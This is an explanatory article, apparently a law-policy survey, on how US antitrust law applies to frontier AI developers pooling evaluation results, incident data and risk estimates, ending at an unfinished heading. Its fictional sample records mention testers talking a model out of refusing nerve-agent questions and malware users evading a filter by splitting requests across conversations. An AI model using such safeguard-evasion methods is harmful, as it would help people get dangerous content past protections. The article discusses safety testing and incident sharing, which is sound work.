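# United States antitrust law on sharing AI risk data between competing developers

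## Competitor information exchange law and the AI risk data at issue

United States antitrust law protects competition between businesses, partly by limiting what competitors may tell each other. Two rivals that swap price lists every month can stop discounting without a price-fixing agreement, because each can see what the other charges and match it. Lawyers use the term information exchange when competitors pass each other non-public business information, directly or through a third party such as a trade association. Information is competitively sensitive when it helps a rival predict or match a company's prices, output, product plans or costs. Many exchanges are harmless or useful, and no general American statute bans information exchange as such. Courts decide case by case which exchanges violate broad prohibitions on restraining trade.

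The law on information exchange between competitors now matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and staff, and each knows things about the dangers of its own models that the others could use. Between 2023 and 2024, the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), together "the agencies", withdrew their guidance on which exchanges were legally safe. In July 2026 the agencies were still revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

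### The data and the reasons to pool it

Risk data, as the term is used here, covers evaluation results, incident data and risk estimates. The sample records that follow are fictional.

Evaluation results are findings from tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a typical record, testers made 200 attempts to talk an unreleased model out of refusing questions about nerve agents and got a usable answer 14 times, or 7 percent.

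Incident data consists of records of harmful or dangerous events involving a model, including misuse, security breaches and loss of control. For example, a developer might record that on March 3 it found 41 accounts using its model to write malware, that the accounts had been active for nine days, and that its filter had missed them because the users split their requests across several conversations.

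A risk estimate is a developer's own judgment of how likely or severe a future harm from its models is. For example, a safety team might estimate a 2 percent chance that, within a year of release, its next model will help an untrained person carry out a biological attack.

The benefit of pooling risk data is clearest for incidents. Malware writers who lose their accounts with one developer can quickly open new ones with another, which won't know about them unless the first has shared what it learned. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives similar reasons for several forms of cooperation. Joint testing can expose one company's blind spots, sharing incidents and near misses keeps others from repeating mistakes, and sharing evaluation methods avoids duplicated work. Developers can also improve their risk estimates by comparing them. A team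 that estimates the probability of a danger at 2 percent has reason to recheck if three rivals estimate it at 10 percent.

Developers have begun to do some of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation of publicly released models in 2025. But in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that fear of antitrust liability holds back deeper exchanges, including some that would survive a lawsuit. He reasons from incentives and does not estimate how much harm sharing would avert or how many exchanges lawyers have stopped. There is better evidence that the worry is real in Anthropic's 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, where the company asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the antitrust laws permit.

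An invented market makes the legal tests easier to apply. Suppose that five frontier developers make all sales of access to frontier models in the United States, with these shares:

| Developer | Market share |
|---|---|
| A | 35% |
| B | 30% |
| C | 20% |
| D | 10% |
| E | 5% |

The market shares do not match any real company's. Real shares would be hard to state because they depend on what counts as a frontier model and on whether one measures revenue, users or computing power.

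### The statutes and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban nearly every business contract, because any contract restrains the people who sign it. Judges have therefore long read "restraint of trade" as "undue restraint", so the section bans only unreasonable agreements.

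Section 1 covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, which all take at least two parties, so a plaintiff must prove an agreement between independent actors before a court considers whether it was reasonable. If developer A posts its test results on its website, and E reads them and decides by itself to delay a model, there is no agreement. If A and E promise to send each other test results before every release, they have an agreement, even if neither promises anything about how it will use them. The agreement need not be in writing, since a court can infer it from how the companies behaved.

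Felstead illustrates the line between a unilateral decision and an agreement with OpenAI's charter, in which the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A promise only to stop competing might count as one company's own decision, but the rival would presumably have to accept assistance, and that acceptance could create an agreement.

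American antitrust law is stricter with joint conduct than with unilateral conduct because joint conduct can end independent decision-making. In its overview of anticompetitive practices, the FTC describes agreements as potentially unreasonable when competitors interact so closely that they no longer act independently, or when they gain the ability to wield market power together. A company acting alone may charge high prices or even hold a monopoly, as long as it does not gain or keep the monopoly by unreasonable methods. In an organized exchange of risk data, membership terms, a confidentiality contract or a shared reporting schedule will usually satisfy the legal requirement of an agreement, so that requirement gives participants little protection.

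Section 5 of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* (2019), bans "unfair methods of competition" and empowers the FTC to prevent them. An FTC fact sheet explains that the Supreme Court has said all Sherman Act violations also violate the FTC Act, which also covers harmful practices outside the Sherman Act's categories. The usual example is an invitation to collude. If company B proposes to its competitor C that both raise prices and C ignores the message, Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply because there is no agreement, but the FTC can still proceed against B. An executive who suggests a joint price rise at a safety meeting therefore risks FTC action as soon as they make the suggestion.

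### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once an agreement exists, a court judges it in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal regardless of motive and without proof of harm. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) confines the rule to a small group of restraints, typically between competitors, that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". The standard examples are price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing up markets. Because the rule allows no defense, judges apply it only to types of agreement they know well. In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the Court called for "considerable experience" with a type of restraint and confidence that it would be struck down in all or almost all instances.

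Everything else falls under the rule of reason, a case-by-case test of whether an agreement harms competition and whether its competitive benefits justify it. The court looks at market power (roughly, the ability to raise prices profitably by cutting output), at the structure of the market and at the agreement's actual effect. In *American Express* the Court described three steps, between which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

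1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive justification: a benefit to competition, such as a better product.
3. If they do, the plaintiff must show that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

Suppose A, B and C, which together hold 85 percent of the invented market, send each other monthly evaluation results for unreleased models, and a business customer sues. At the first step, the customer could offer direct evidence of harm to competition, such as higher prices or lower quality caused by the exchange. It could also argue indirectly, by proving market power and offering some evidence that the exchange harms competition. The 85 percent share would help show market power but would not prove the harm.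 A plaintiff normally also has to define the market, although the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *American Express* that it had not needed a precise market definition to condemn some agreements between competitors not to compete.

If the customer succeeded at that step, the developers might answer that the pooled results let each of them sell a more reliable model. The customer could then reply that the developers would learn just as much if they removed release dates from the results and shared them through an outside body.

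In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much less restrictive the alternative must be. College athletes challenged rules by which the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and its member schools limited what the schools could give them. The NCAA barely disputed that the rules held down compensation, but defended them as a way to keep college sport distinct from professional sport, and so attractive to viewers. The trial court accepted that some of the rules might do this, but found the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, far stricter than necessary. The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously. It said defendants need not use the least restrictive means, because a skilled lawyer can always imagine a slightly less restrictive rule. The athletes won because they had shown that *substantially* less restrictive rules would serve the same purpose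 equally well. The Court added that the three steps are not a "rote checklist", and that a court may need only a quick look when an agreement plainly will harm competition or plainly cannot harm it.

Which of the two rules applies matters a great deal to a developer facing a lawsuit. A brief by 65 professors, which the Court cited in *Alston*, counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977. In 809 of them, or 90 percent, the plaintiff lost because it did not show a substantial anticompetitive effect. The count covers all kinds of agreements, many of them between suppliers and distributors, which courts treat more leniently than agreements between rivals, so it does not mean that a frontier developer would have a 90 percent chance of winning. Winning can also take years. The government and several states sued American Express in October 2010, and the company went through a seven-week trial,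 lost in 2015, won on appeal in 2016 and secured its final victory only in June 2018.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The DOJ can enforce the Sherman Act through civil suits, and only the DOJ can bring federal prosecutions under it. A Section 1 violation is a felony, for which the U.S. Code sets maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a corporation and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. The corporate fine can be higher if the conspirators' gain or their victims' loss exceeds $100 million. In practice, prosecutors bring Section 1 charges only for clear cartel conduct such as price-fixing, so they are unlikely to target an exchange limited to test results and incidents. If a violation injures the federal government, for example by causing it to overpay for AI services, the government can claim three times its loss under the U.S. Code's *Suits by United States;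 amount of recovery; prejudgment interest*.

The FTC has sole authority to bring cases under the FTC Act. It can order a company to stop a practice, but it cannot collect treble damages. Its policy is less separate from the DOJ's than it once was, because a Supreme Court decision has left the commission as beholden to the White House as the DOJ is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

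State attorneys general act independently of the federal government. Under the same part of the U.S. Code, they can sue in federal court on behalf of their states' residents and recover three times the damages, but businesses have to bring their own claims. In a price-fixing case, the state may prove total damages by sampling or other statistical methods, without tracing each resident's loss, which makes a suit over millions of small subscriptions practical. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes.

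Private plaintiffs are the largest and least predictable group. Anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation may sue under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) and recover three times their damages (treble damages), the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Treble damages make it worthwhile for plaintiffs to pursue violations that are hard to discover and expensive to prove, and they give defendants a reason to settle even weak claims.

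Joint liability adds to the risk, especially for a small developer that joins an exchange the larger ones run carelessly. Each participant in an unlawful agreement is liable for all the damages, whatever its share of sales. Suppose a court finds that all five developers in the invented market used an exchange to keep prices up, and that customers overpaid by $40 million, spread in proportion to market share. Trebling brings the award to $120 million. E's customers overpaid by 5 percent of the $40 million, or $2 million, but the plaintiffs may collect the full $120 million from E. E could not make the others pay their part, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives no right to contribution.

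### The legal weight of agency guidance

According to the FTC's guide to the antitrust statutes, Congress wrote them in general terms and left courts to decide which practices are illegal "based on the facts of each case". The agencies' guidelines describe how they intend to use their own discretion. A judge may find the reasoning persuasive but is free to reject it. The agencies also have no power to waive the statutory claims of customers seeking treble damages or of state attorneys general.

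The term "safe harbor" refers to conditions under which conduct is protected, but the protection differs between agency guidance and statutes. In agency guidance, where a safe harbor is also commonly called a "safety zone", the DOJ and the FTC promise only that they will not challenge the conduct. A statutory safe harbor is a rule of law that binds every court and plaintiff. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to create special immunities and directed industries that want one to Congress, which has passed them for agricultural cooperatives, insurance and joint operating agreements between newspapers.

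Guidance is still useful because companies can learn from it what the two federal enforcers are likely to leave alone, and the agencies can write it faster than Congress can pass a law. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel on safety cooperation between AI companies, preferred guidance to a statutory exemption partly because outdated guidance is easier to amend or withdraw. That flexibility is a risk for a company that has built an exchange around the guidance, because plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages. A customer who suffered a loss in June 2024, while the agencies' collaboration guidelines were still in place, could sue until June 2028, even though the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024.

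## What the withdrawn safe harbors covered and what guidance remains

For more than two decades, a company that wanted to exchange information with a competitor could consult two sets of agency guidance. The first, from 1996, concerned health care and included conditions under which hospitals and doctors could take part in surveys of prices and wages. Companies in many other industries adopted those conditions. The second, from 2000, covered collaborations between competitors in any industry. The agencies withdrew the health care guidance in 2023 and the general guidance in December 2024.

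### The 1996 conditions for price and wage surveys

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission first issued antitrust guidance for health care in September 1993, after some in the industry said that uncertainty about enforcement might deter mergers and joint ventures that could lower costs. The agencies revised the guidance twice, and the second revision, *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), contains nine statements on subjects ranging from hospital mergers to joint purchasing.

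Statement 6 deals with written surveys of the prices of health care services, or of the pay and benefits of health care staff. The agencies promised that, "absent extraordinary circumstances", they would not challenge a provider for taking part in a survey that met these conditions:

1. A third party, such as a trade association, a university or a government agency, managed the survey.
2. The data was more than three months old.
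3. At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
4. No provider's data made up more than 25 percent of a statistic on a weighted basis.
5. Recipients could not work out from the results what any particular provider charged or paid.

The conditions make it hard to use a survey for collusion. Suppose several hospitals want to keep the price of a scan high, and one quietly starts offering insurers a discount. If the others could see its current price, they could retaliate until it ended the discount. An average of five hospitals' prices from last quarter doesn't show them which hospital cut its price, or whether the discount still applies. The 25 percent limit addresses markets where one hospital is so large that an average weighted by sales would be close to its own price.

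A survey that failed a safe harbor condition was not automatically unlawful. The agencies would weigh its likely harm to competition against its justification, and they noted that a public survey started by someone other than the providers might raise no concern. But they considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive.

Two other statements covered information that providers jointly give to purchasers such as insurers. For fee information, Statement 5 repeated the survey conditions, except that purchasers could receive current figures as long as the competing providers saw only old ones. Statement 4 covered medical data that bears on the quality or efficiency of treatment, and it set no age limit on the data and no minimum number of contributors. A medical society could collect its members' results with a surgical procedure and present them to an insurer. Doctors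 could also develop suggested standards for treating patients, but they could not threaten to boycott an insurer that rejected their recommendations.

Statement 4 is the part of the 1996 guidance closest to risk data, because a model's test results, like surgical outcomes, describe how well and how safely something works. But the agencies were protecting disclosure to customers. The analogy would have been fair for five developers that jointly told hospitals how often their released models gave dangerous medical advice, but it is much weaker for developers that send each other results for unreleased models.

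### How other industries came to rely on the conditions

The agencies wrote the statements for health care. Four years later, the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) still listed them among documents for "special contexts". But the agencies later extended the survey conditions beyond health care. The law firm WilmerHale's memo *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) cites a 2014 public statement in which the FTC applied the framework generally, and notes that the DOJ cited it in guidance to other industries, including for human resource professionals.

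By 2023 the conditions had become the foundation of information exchanges in a wide variety of industries, according to another law firm's notice, ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces Withdrawal of Information Sharing Safety Zone*. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, similarly says in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that many stakeholders treated the framework as generally applicable. None of these sources gives the number of exchanges that depended on it. The framework probably appealed to them partly because several of its conditions are numerical. A trade association could check the age of its data and count its contributors without hiring an economist. The agencies offered no comparable test for information exchanges in their general guidelines of 2000.

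### Why the agencies withdrew the health care statements

The DOJ acted first, formally withdrawing the safe harbors on February 3, 2023. The day before, Doha Mekki, a senior official in its Antitrust Division, explained the decision at a conference in Miami. She said that the safe harbors' conditions dated from a time of manila envelopes and fax machines, and that harmful exchanges could satisfy many or even all of them (Mekki, 2023, *Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks at GCR Live*). She then gave a reason against each of three conditions.

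- *Third-party manager.* An exchange through an intermediary can harm competition as much as a direct one, and sometimes more.
- *Data more than three months old.* Machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data valuable to a competitor.
- *At least five contributors.* Large groups can also collude. In a 2022 case over the exchange of wage information, the DOJ alleged that at least 15 poultry processors had taken part. Mekki added that a count of five gives especially little assurance when the participants together hold a large share of the market.

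Mekki's comment about combined share matters most for frontier developers. The 1996 conditions limited each contributor's weight in a statistic but not the contributors' combined market share, so companies that together made every sale in a market could qualify. Her argument about old data applies less clearly to risk data. An algorithm given months of a rival's past prices may well predict its next price, but her examples all concerned prices, pay, production and sales, and none involved technical or safety information.

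The Department of Justice's formal notice, *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*, called the health care statements "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing and said the department would enforce the law case by case. Mekki had said the division had no immediate plans to replace the statements.

The FTC followed with its own withdrawal in July 2023, by a vote of 3–0. Its withdrawal statement complained that companies had used the survey conditions in industries the agencies had never contemplated, for example to share wage and benefit information with other employers. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the general 2014 statement that WilmerHale attributes to the agency.

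### The 2000 guidelines on collaboration

After 2023, companies outside health care still had the general guidelines, in which the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice defined a competitor collaboration broadly. The definition covered one or more agreements between competitors, other than mergers, to engage in economic activity, and the resulting activity. The agencies noted that information sharing may take place through such collaborations, so the guidelines could cover an organized exchange of risk data.

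The agencies accepted that sharing information among competitors can be procompetitive and is often reasonably necessary. Partners in joint research, for instance, may have to share technology and know-how. Their main worry was that shared information might help companies collude on price, output or other terms, and they gave three comparisons for judging the danger, each with other things being equal:

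| More likely to raise concern | Less likely to raise concern |
|---|---|
| Prices, output, costs and strategic plans | Less competitively sensitive subjects |
| Current operations and future plans | Historical information |
| Data about an individual company | Aggregated data that hides each company's figures |

The agencies suggested that companies could lower the risk further by keeping marketing staff out of a research collaboration, or by letting only certain individuals or an independent third party see sensitive material.

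In one hypothetical example from the guidelines, two small companies that make network software sell it through a joint venture but set their own prices. The venture collects customers' comments and reports every quarter. Both companies receive the comments about network software in general, but each receives product-specific comments only about its own products. The agencies saw little chance that this would raise prices or reduce quality or innovation, and because the companies had small market shares, they would have ended the investigation there. A summary of attack methods that work against most models resembles the general comments, but a report on a flaw in a single developer's model resembles the product-specific comments, which the companies did not exchange.

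The agencies also regarded most joint research and development agreements as procompetitive. They thought these agreements might be less likely than other collaborations to support collusion over research itself, because companies often do research in secret and cannot easily check whether a partner is keeping to a deal. This reasoning is weaker when developers exchange test results for unreleased models, because each can then see how far the others have got.

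#### The two safe harbors

Under the first, general safe harbor, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration, absent extraordinary circumstances, if the participants and the collaboration together held no more than 20 percent of each market where it might affect competition. In the agencies' example, two companies with 6 percent each form a venture that has another 3 percent, so they qualify with a total of 15 percent. If a third company with 6 percent joins, the total rises to 21 percent, which is over the limit.

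The second safe harbor covered research in what the agencies called an innovation market, meaning the research directed at particular new or improved products or processes, together with its close substitutes. The agencies would not challenge a collaboration for its effect on such a market if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to do research that was a close substitute for the collaboration's. To judge whether a rival effort was a close substitute, the agencies would consider its scale, funding, staff, timing and ability to bring a product to market, among other things.

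Neither safe harbor covered agreements that are illegal per se or so plainly harmful that the agencies would challenge them without a detailed market analysis. In another of the guidelines' examples, three battery makers can each launch a battery that lasts 100 years, but expect lower total profits if all of them do. They agree to build batteries only with a copper part that the new product cannot use, so none of them launches it. The agencies said they would probably challenge this as a per se illegal agreement not to compete on output, because it did not support any joint work by the companies. Coordinated delay, meaning an agreement between developers to postpone or limit the training or release of models, resembles the battery example in form, even if the developers' motive is safety, so developers could not have relied on either safe harbor to cover it.

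### The December 2024 withdrawal

The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines on December 11, 2024, with a short joint statement and no replacement. Bedoya (2024), who voted for withdrawal, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that court decisions since 2000 had changed the law and that the guidelines relied on policy documents that were themselves outdated or withdrawn. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) quotes two further reasons from the joint statement: the guidelines did not account for technologies such as artificial intelligence and algorithmic pricing, and they risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes".

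The argument from case law is the least convincing of these. The agencies cited five decisions, three of them from the Supreme Court. *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance*, a comment by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, calls the argument debatable and objects that the agencies did not explain how the cases had changed the law. One of the five, *Alston*, supports the guidelines on one point, because its test of substantially less restrictive rules is nearly the same as the agencies' test in 2000, which asked whether "practical, significantly less restrictive" means were available.

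The objection that the antitrust statutes contain no 20 percent rule is accurate, but the agencies had never presented their safe harbors as rules of law. Accepting that objection would rule out any numerical safe harbor in agency guidance, including one for risk data.

The FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidance, and the dissenters objected mainly to the timing and the lack of a replacement. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the commission should revisit its guidance from time to time, but objected to doing so 40 days before a new president's inauguration. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that withdrawal without new guidance, or even a plan for it, "leaves businesses grasping in the dark". Bedoya answered that it was worse to leave flawed guidance in place for businesses to rely on by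 mistake, and that the agencies had pointed companies to the relevant statutes and cases.

Withdrawing the guidelines did not make any collaboration illegal. The agencies cautioned companies not to read the withdrawal as a change in how they would scrutinize collaborations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' alert *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The three comparisons for information exchange therefore remain a reasonable guide to what agency staff will look for, although companies can no longer hold the agencies to them.

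### The five-developer market under the old safe harbors

The hypothetical market from the first section, in which developers A to E hold 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent, shows how much the old safe harbors would have covered.

#### The survey conditions

Suppose the 1996 survey conditions applied to risk data. Five developers each tell a university how often testers got dangerous answers from a model four months ago. The rates are 4 percent for A, 6 for B, 8 for C, 10 for D and 12 for E, and the university sends back only an average.

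If the university weights the rates by market share, the average is 6.4 percent. A supplies 35 percent of the statistic and B 30 percent, so both exceed the 25 percent limit and the survey fails. If it uses a simple average, the result is 8 percent, each developer supplies 20 percent, and all five pass. The agencies did not specify how to choose the weights. For prices, weighting by sales makes sense because it gives the average price that customers pay. For test results, a simple average is at least as natural, so the developers would have had a good argument for using one.

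They would barely have qualified, though. If E left, only four contributors would remain and the survey would fail under any weighting. The average might also reveal a contributor's rate. The five rates add up to 40, so A can subtract its own 4 and learn that the others average 9 percent. If B, C and D have published their rates, A can subtract those too and find that E's is exactly 12 percent. The survey would then fail the condition that recipients must not be able to identify any contributor's figure.

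Incident data fits the conditions even less well. The developer in the earlier example found 41 accounts writing malware on March 3. Under the three-month condition, it could not have shared this until June, and then only as part of a statistic with at least four other contributors. By then the users would probably have moved to another developer, and a statistic would not help that developer recognize them.

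#### The 2000 safe harbors

An exchange between all five developers has a combined share of 100 percent, five times the limit for the general safe harbor. It fails the research safe harbor too, because no independent research effort remains outside. Smaller groups get different results:

| Participants | 1996 survey conditions | 20 percent safe harbor | Research safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Pass with a simple average; fail when weighted by market share | Fail (100%) | Fail (none outside) |
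| A, B and C | Fail (three contributors) | Fail (85%) | Fail (two outside) |
| A and B | Fail (two contributors) | Fail (65%) | Pass (three outside) |
| D and E | Fail (two contributors) | Pass (15%) | Pass (three outside) |

D and E are the only pair with a combined share under 20 percent. The next smallest pair, C and E, reaches 25 percent. An exchange between D and E would also be the least useful for safety, because it would leave out the developers that make 85 percent of sales.

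The research safe harbor was more generous, since any two developers could have used it, including the two largest. But it covered only effects on research, so the agencies could still have challenged A and B over the effect of their exchange on prices. It also required C, D and E all to be serious competitors in research. If E had lacked the money or computing power to keep up, only two competing efforts would have remained, and A and B would have lost the protection.

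The result would also have depended on which research the agencies considered. If an exchange affected only the development of testing methods, universities and independent testing organizations might have counted as outside efforts, and all five developers might then have qualified. If it affected the development of frontier models, those organizations would not have counted, because they don't build such models.

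### How much protection frontier developers lost

When the agencies withdrew the 1996 statements, frontier developers lost almost nothing that formally applied to them. The survey conditions covered prices and pay, Statement 5 covered fees, and Statement 4 covered medical data that providers gave to purchasers. The agencies had made no promise about AI safety results, though a lawyer could have argued that they should tolerate an exchange of those results at least as much as a wage survey run on the same terms, and agency officials might well have agreed.

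The 2000 guidelines applied to competing AI developers. When the agencies withdrew them, developers lost a conditional safe harbor for research by two companies, or by small companies with a low combined market share. An exchange that included all the leading developers would have had no safe harbor unless the agencies accepted a narrow definition of the research at stake. For such an exchange, the greater loss is a published method that a company could follow in advance and cite if an official later questioned the exchange.

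OpenAI and Anthropic ran their joint evaluation of public models after both sets of guidance had been withdrawn, so the withdrawal did not end cooperation. But that evaluation is little evidence of whether lawyers would approve a standing exchange among five developers about unreleased models.

### Guidance still in force

The agencies left several related documents in place. Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's briefing of February 2026, refers to the first three below, and Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* mentions the fourth:

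- *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (January 2017). These could matter if a developer licensed a patented or copyrighted testing tool to a rival.
- *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (January 2017). These are relevant to an exchange that includes foreign developers.
- *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (January 2025). Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, so these apply if talk at a safety meeting turns to pay or hiring.
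- The agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which bears on some incident data.

None of the four deals generally with exchanges of evaluation results or risk estimates.

### The 2026 inquiry

By early 2026 Ferguson, who had dissented from the withdrawal, was chairman of the FTC. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations between competitors. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, said replacing the guidelines was key to promoting certainty.

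The agencies asked the public about three things:

- which topics would benefit from more guidance, such as joint licensing or conditions on dealing with competitors;
- which new technologies and business models would benefit, such as algorithmic pricing, "information and data sharing" or labor collaborations;
- which legal, economic or technological developments they should take into account in revising the old guidelines.

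Information sharing is therefore within the inquiry's scope, but the agencies did not mention AI safety or risk data. They committed only to considering new guidance, which they said would build on the 2000 guidelines. Anyone could file a comment of up to 18 pages in Docket No. ATR-2026-0001, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* (2026). A week before the original deadline of April 24, the agencies extended it to May 21, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

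*New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), a notice the law firm Williams Mullen published two days before the comment deadline, expected new guidance shortly after the deadline and thought it would probably cover data sharing. As of mid-November 2026, however, the agencies appeared to have published neither draft nor final guidelines.

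## Deciding whether an exchange is judged per se or under the rule of reason

A lawyer who reviews an exchange of risk data first has to find out what the developers have agreed to. An agreement to tell each other facts falls under the rule of reason. An agreement about what to do with those facts may be illegal per se, whatever its effects. Here are four situations, with A and B, the two largest developers in the invented market:

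| Situation | What the developers have agreed | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes its own test results | Nothing | None under Section 1 |
| A and B send each other results, and each decides alone what to do | To exchange information | Rule of reason |
| A and B exchange results, and a plaintiff claims that they have secretly agreed to hold back models | To exchange information, plus whatever the plaintiff can prove | Per se, if the secret agreement is of a per se type; otherwise rule of reason |
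| A and B exchange results so that both can postpone a model when either one fails a test | To limit what they release | Disputed |

Publication is the safest of these, although a public statement can be an offer. If A announces that it will delay releasing its next model until summer provided B does the same, and B publicly accepts, a court could find an agreement even though the two never met.

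A plaintiff who alleges a secret agreement uses the exchange as evidence, asking the court to infer from the reports and meetings that A and B also agreed on how they would behave. If that fails, the plaintiff can still challenge the exchange itself, but then has to prove that it harmed competition.

### How the Supreme Court drew the lines

The Supreme Court worked out these distinctions mainly in four cases, all about sellers of basic industrial goods.

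In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), 365 hardwood producers, who accounted for about a third of the country's output, took part in a trade association's "Open Competition Plan". They sent the association daily reports of every sale and shipment, and monthly reports of production and stock. The association sent the details to all the members, including prices and the names of buyers. Members met often, and the association's manager of statistics urged them not to overproduce. None of them had promised to charge a certain price or to cut output, but the Court still found a conspiracy to do both. It relied on the minute detail of the reports, the talk at the meetings and the steep price rises that followed.

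Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Court upheld an exchange between 22 companies that made about 70 percent of the flooring in question. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates, and figures for past sales, prices and stocks. By the time of the suit, its summaries did not identify individual companies, and it made the statistics public. The companies met, but the government did not prove that they had agreed on prices or production. The Court held that competitors may openly collect and discuss such facts as long as they do not agree, or try to agree, on prices or production.

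The defendants in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) lost even though they did far less than the hardwood producers. Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, who accounted for about 90 percent of shipments from plants in the Southeast, told each other when asked the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They did this irregularly and made no promise to keep to any price. But there were few major sellers, the boxes were nearly identical, and buyers chose mainly on price. The Court concluded that the exchange had kept prices steadier than they would otherwise have been, and that this was enough to make it illegal.

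*Container* left lawyers unsure whether exchanging current prices was illegal per se. The Court answered in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case against plasterboard makers who had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. The trial judge had told jurors that the law presumed the defendants had intended any effect the calls had on prices. The Supreme Court rejected that instruction because a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. It also said that exchanges of price information are not illegal per se, since some make markets more competitive. It said courts should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Lower courts have followed this approach in civil cases such as *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), which concerned an exchange of salary data.

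If even exchanges of current prices are judged under the rule of reason, a bare exchange of test results should be too. None of the four cases concerned technical or safety data, so developers have no direct precedent, but they have little reason to expect harsher treatment than companies that exchanged prices. The greater danger is that a safety exchange comes to resemble the hardwood plan. A weekly call on which each developer goes through its unreleased models and the chair urges everyone to slow down would share that plan's detail, frequent meetings and exhortation.

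*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), decided the same day as *Maple Flooring*, is a closer and more favorable precedent for sharing incident data. Cement makers sold to builders at a fixed price for a specific job. Some builders ordered the full amount for one job from several makers, and if the market price rose, they took all of it and used the surplus elsewhere. The makers shared details of these contracts to catch the practice and told each other which customers were behind on their bills. The Court found both exchanges lawful, and the government had not shown any agreement on whom to refuse credit. Developers that warn each other about accounts caught writing malware have a similar purpose. The comparison would be weaker if they also agreed to all ban anyone that one of them had banned.

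### What a plaintiff must allege

Few exchanges come with a written promise to hold back products, so plaintiffs usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers sued the large regional phone companies, which had stayed out of each other's territories and resisted new competitors in their own. The customers inferred an agreement from this parallel conduct. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy isn't enough for a case to go forward. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, because companies often behave alike for reasons of their own, and defendants should not have to go through years of costly document searches over a weak claim.

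The plaintiffs in *Twombly* also relied on a public statement. The head of one phone company had told a newspaper that competing in another company's territory might make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Court was not persuaded, noting that judges may read the whole of an article quoted in a complaint. It pointed out that the executive had also called the business model for entering new territories unsustainable, which gave his company an independent reason to stay out.

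Suppose A, B and C each postpone releasing a model in the month after a widely reported security breach. Under *Twombly* that is weak evidence of an agreement, since each had reason to recheck its own safeguards. Their membership in a risk data exchange shows that they had an opportunity to agree, but doesn't on its own establish that they did. If meeting notes record that B would wait as long as A did, however, a judge would very probably let the case proceed.

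A plaintiff who challenges only an openly organized exchange can cite its membership contract as the agreement, but must still plausibly allege that the exchange harms competition.

### How a shared evaluator or industry body becomes a hub

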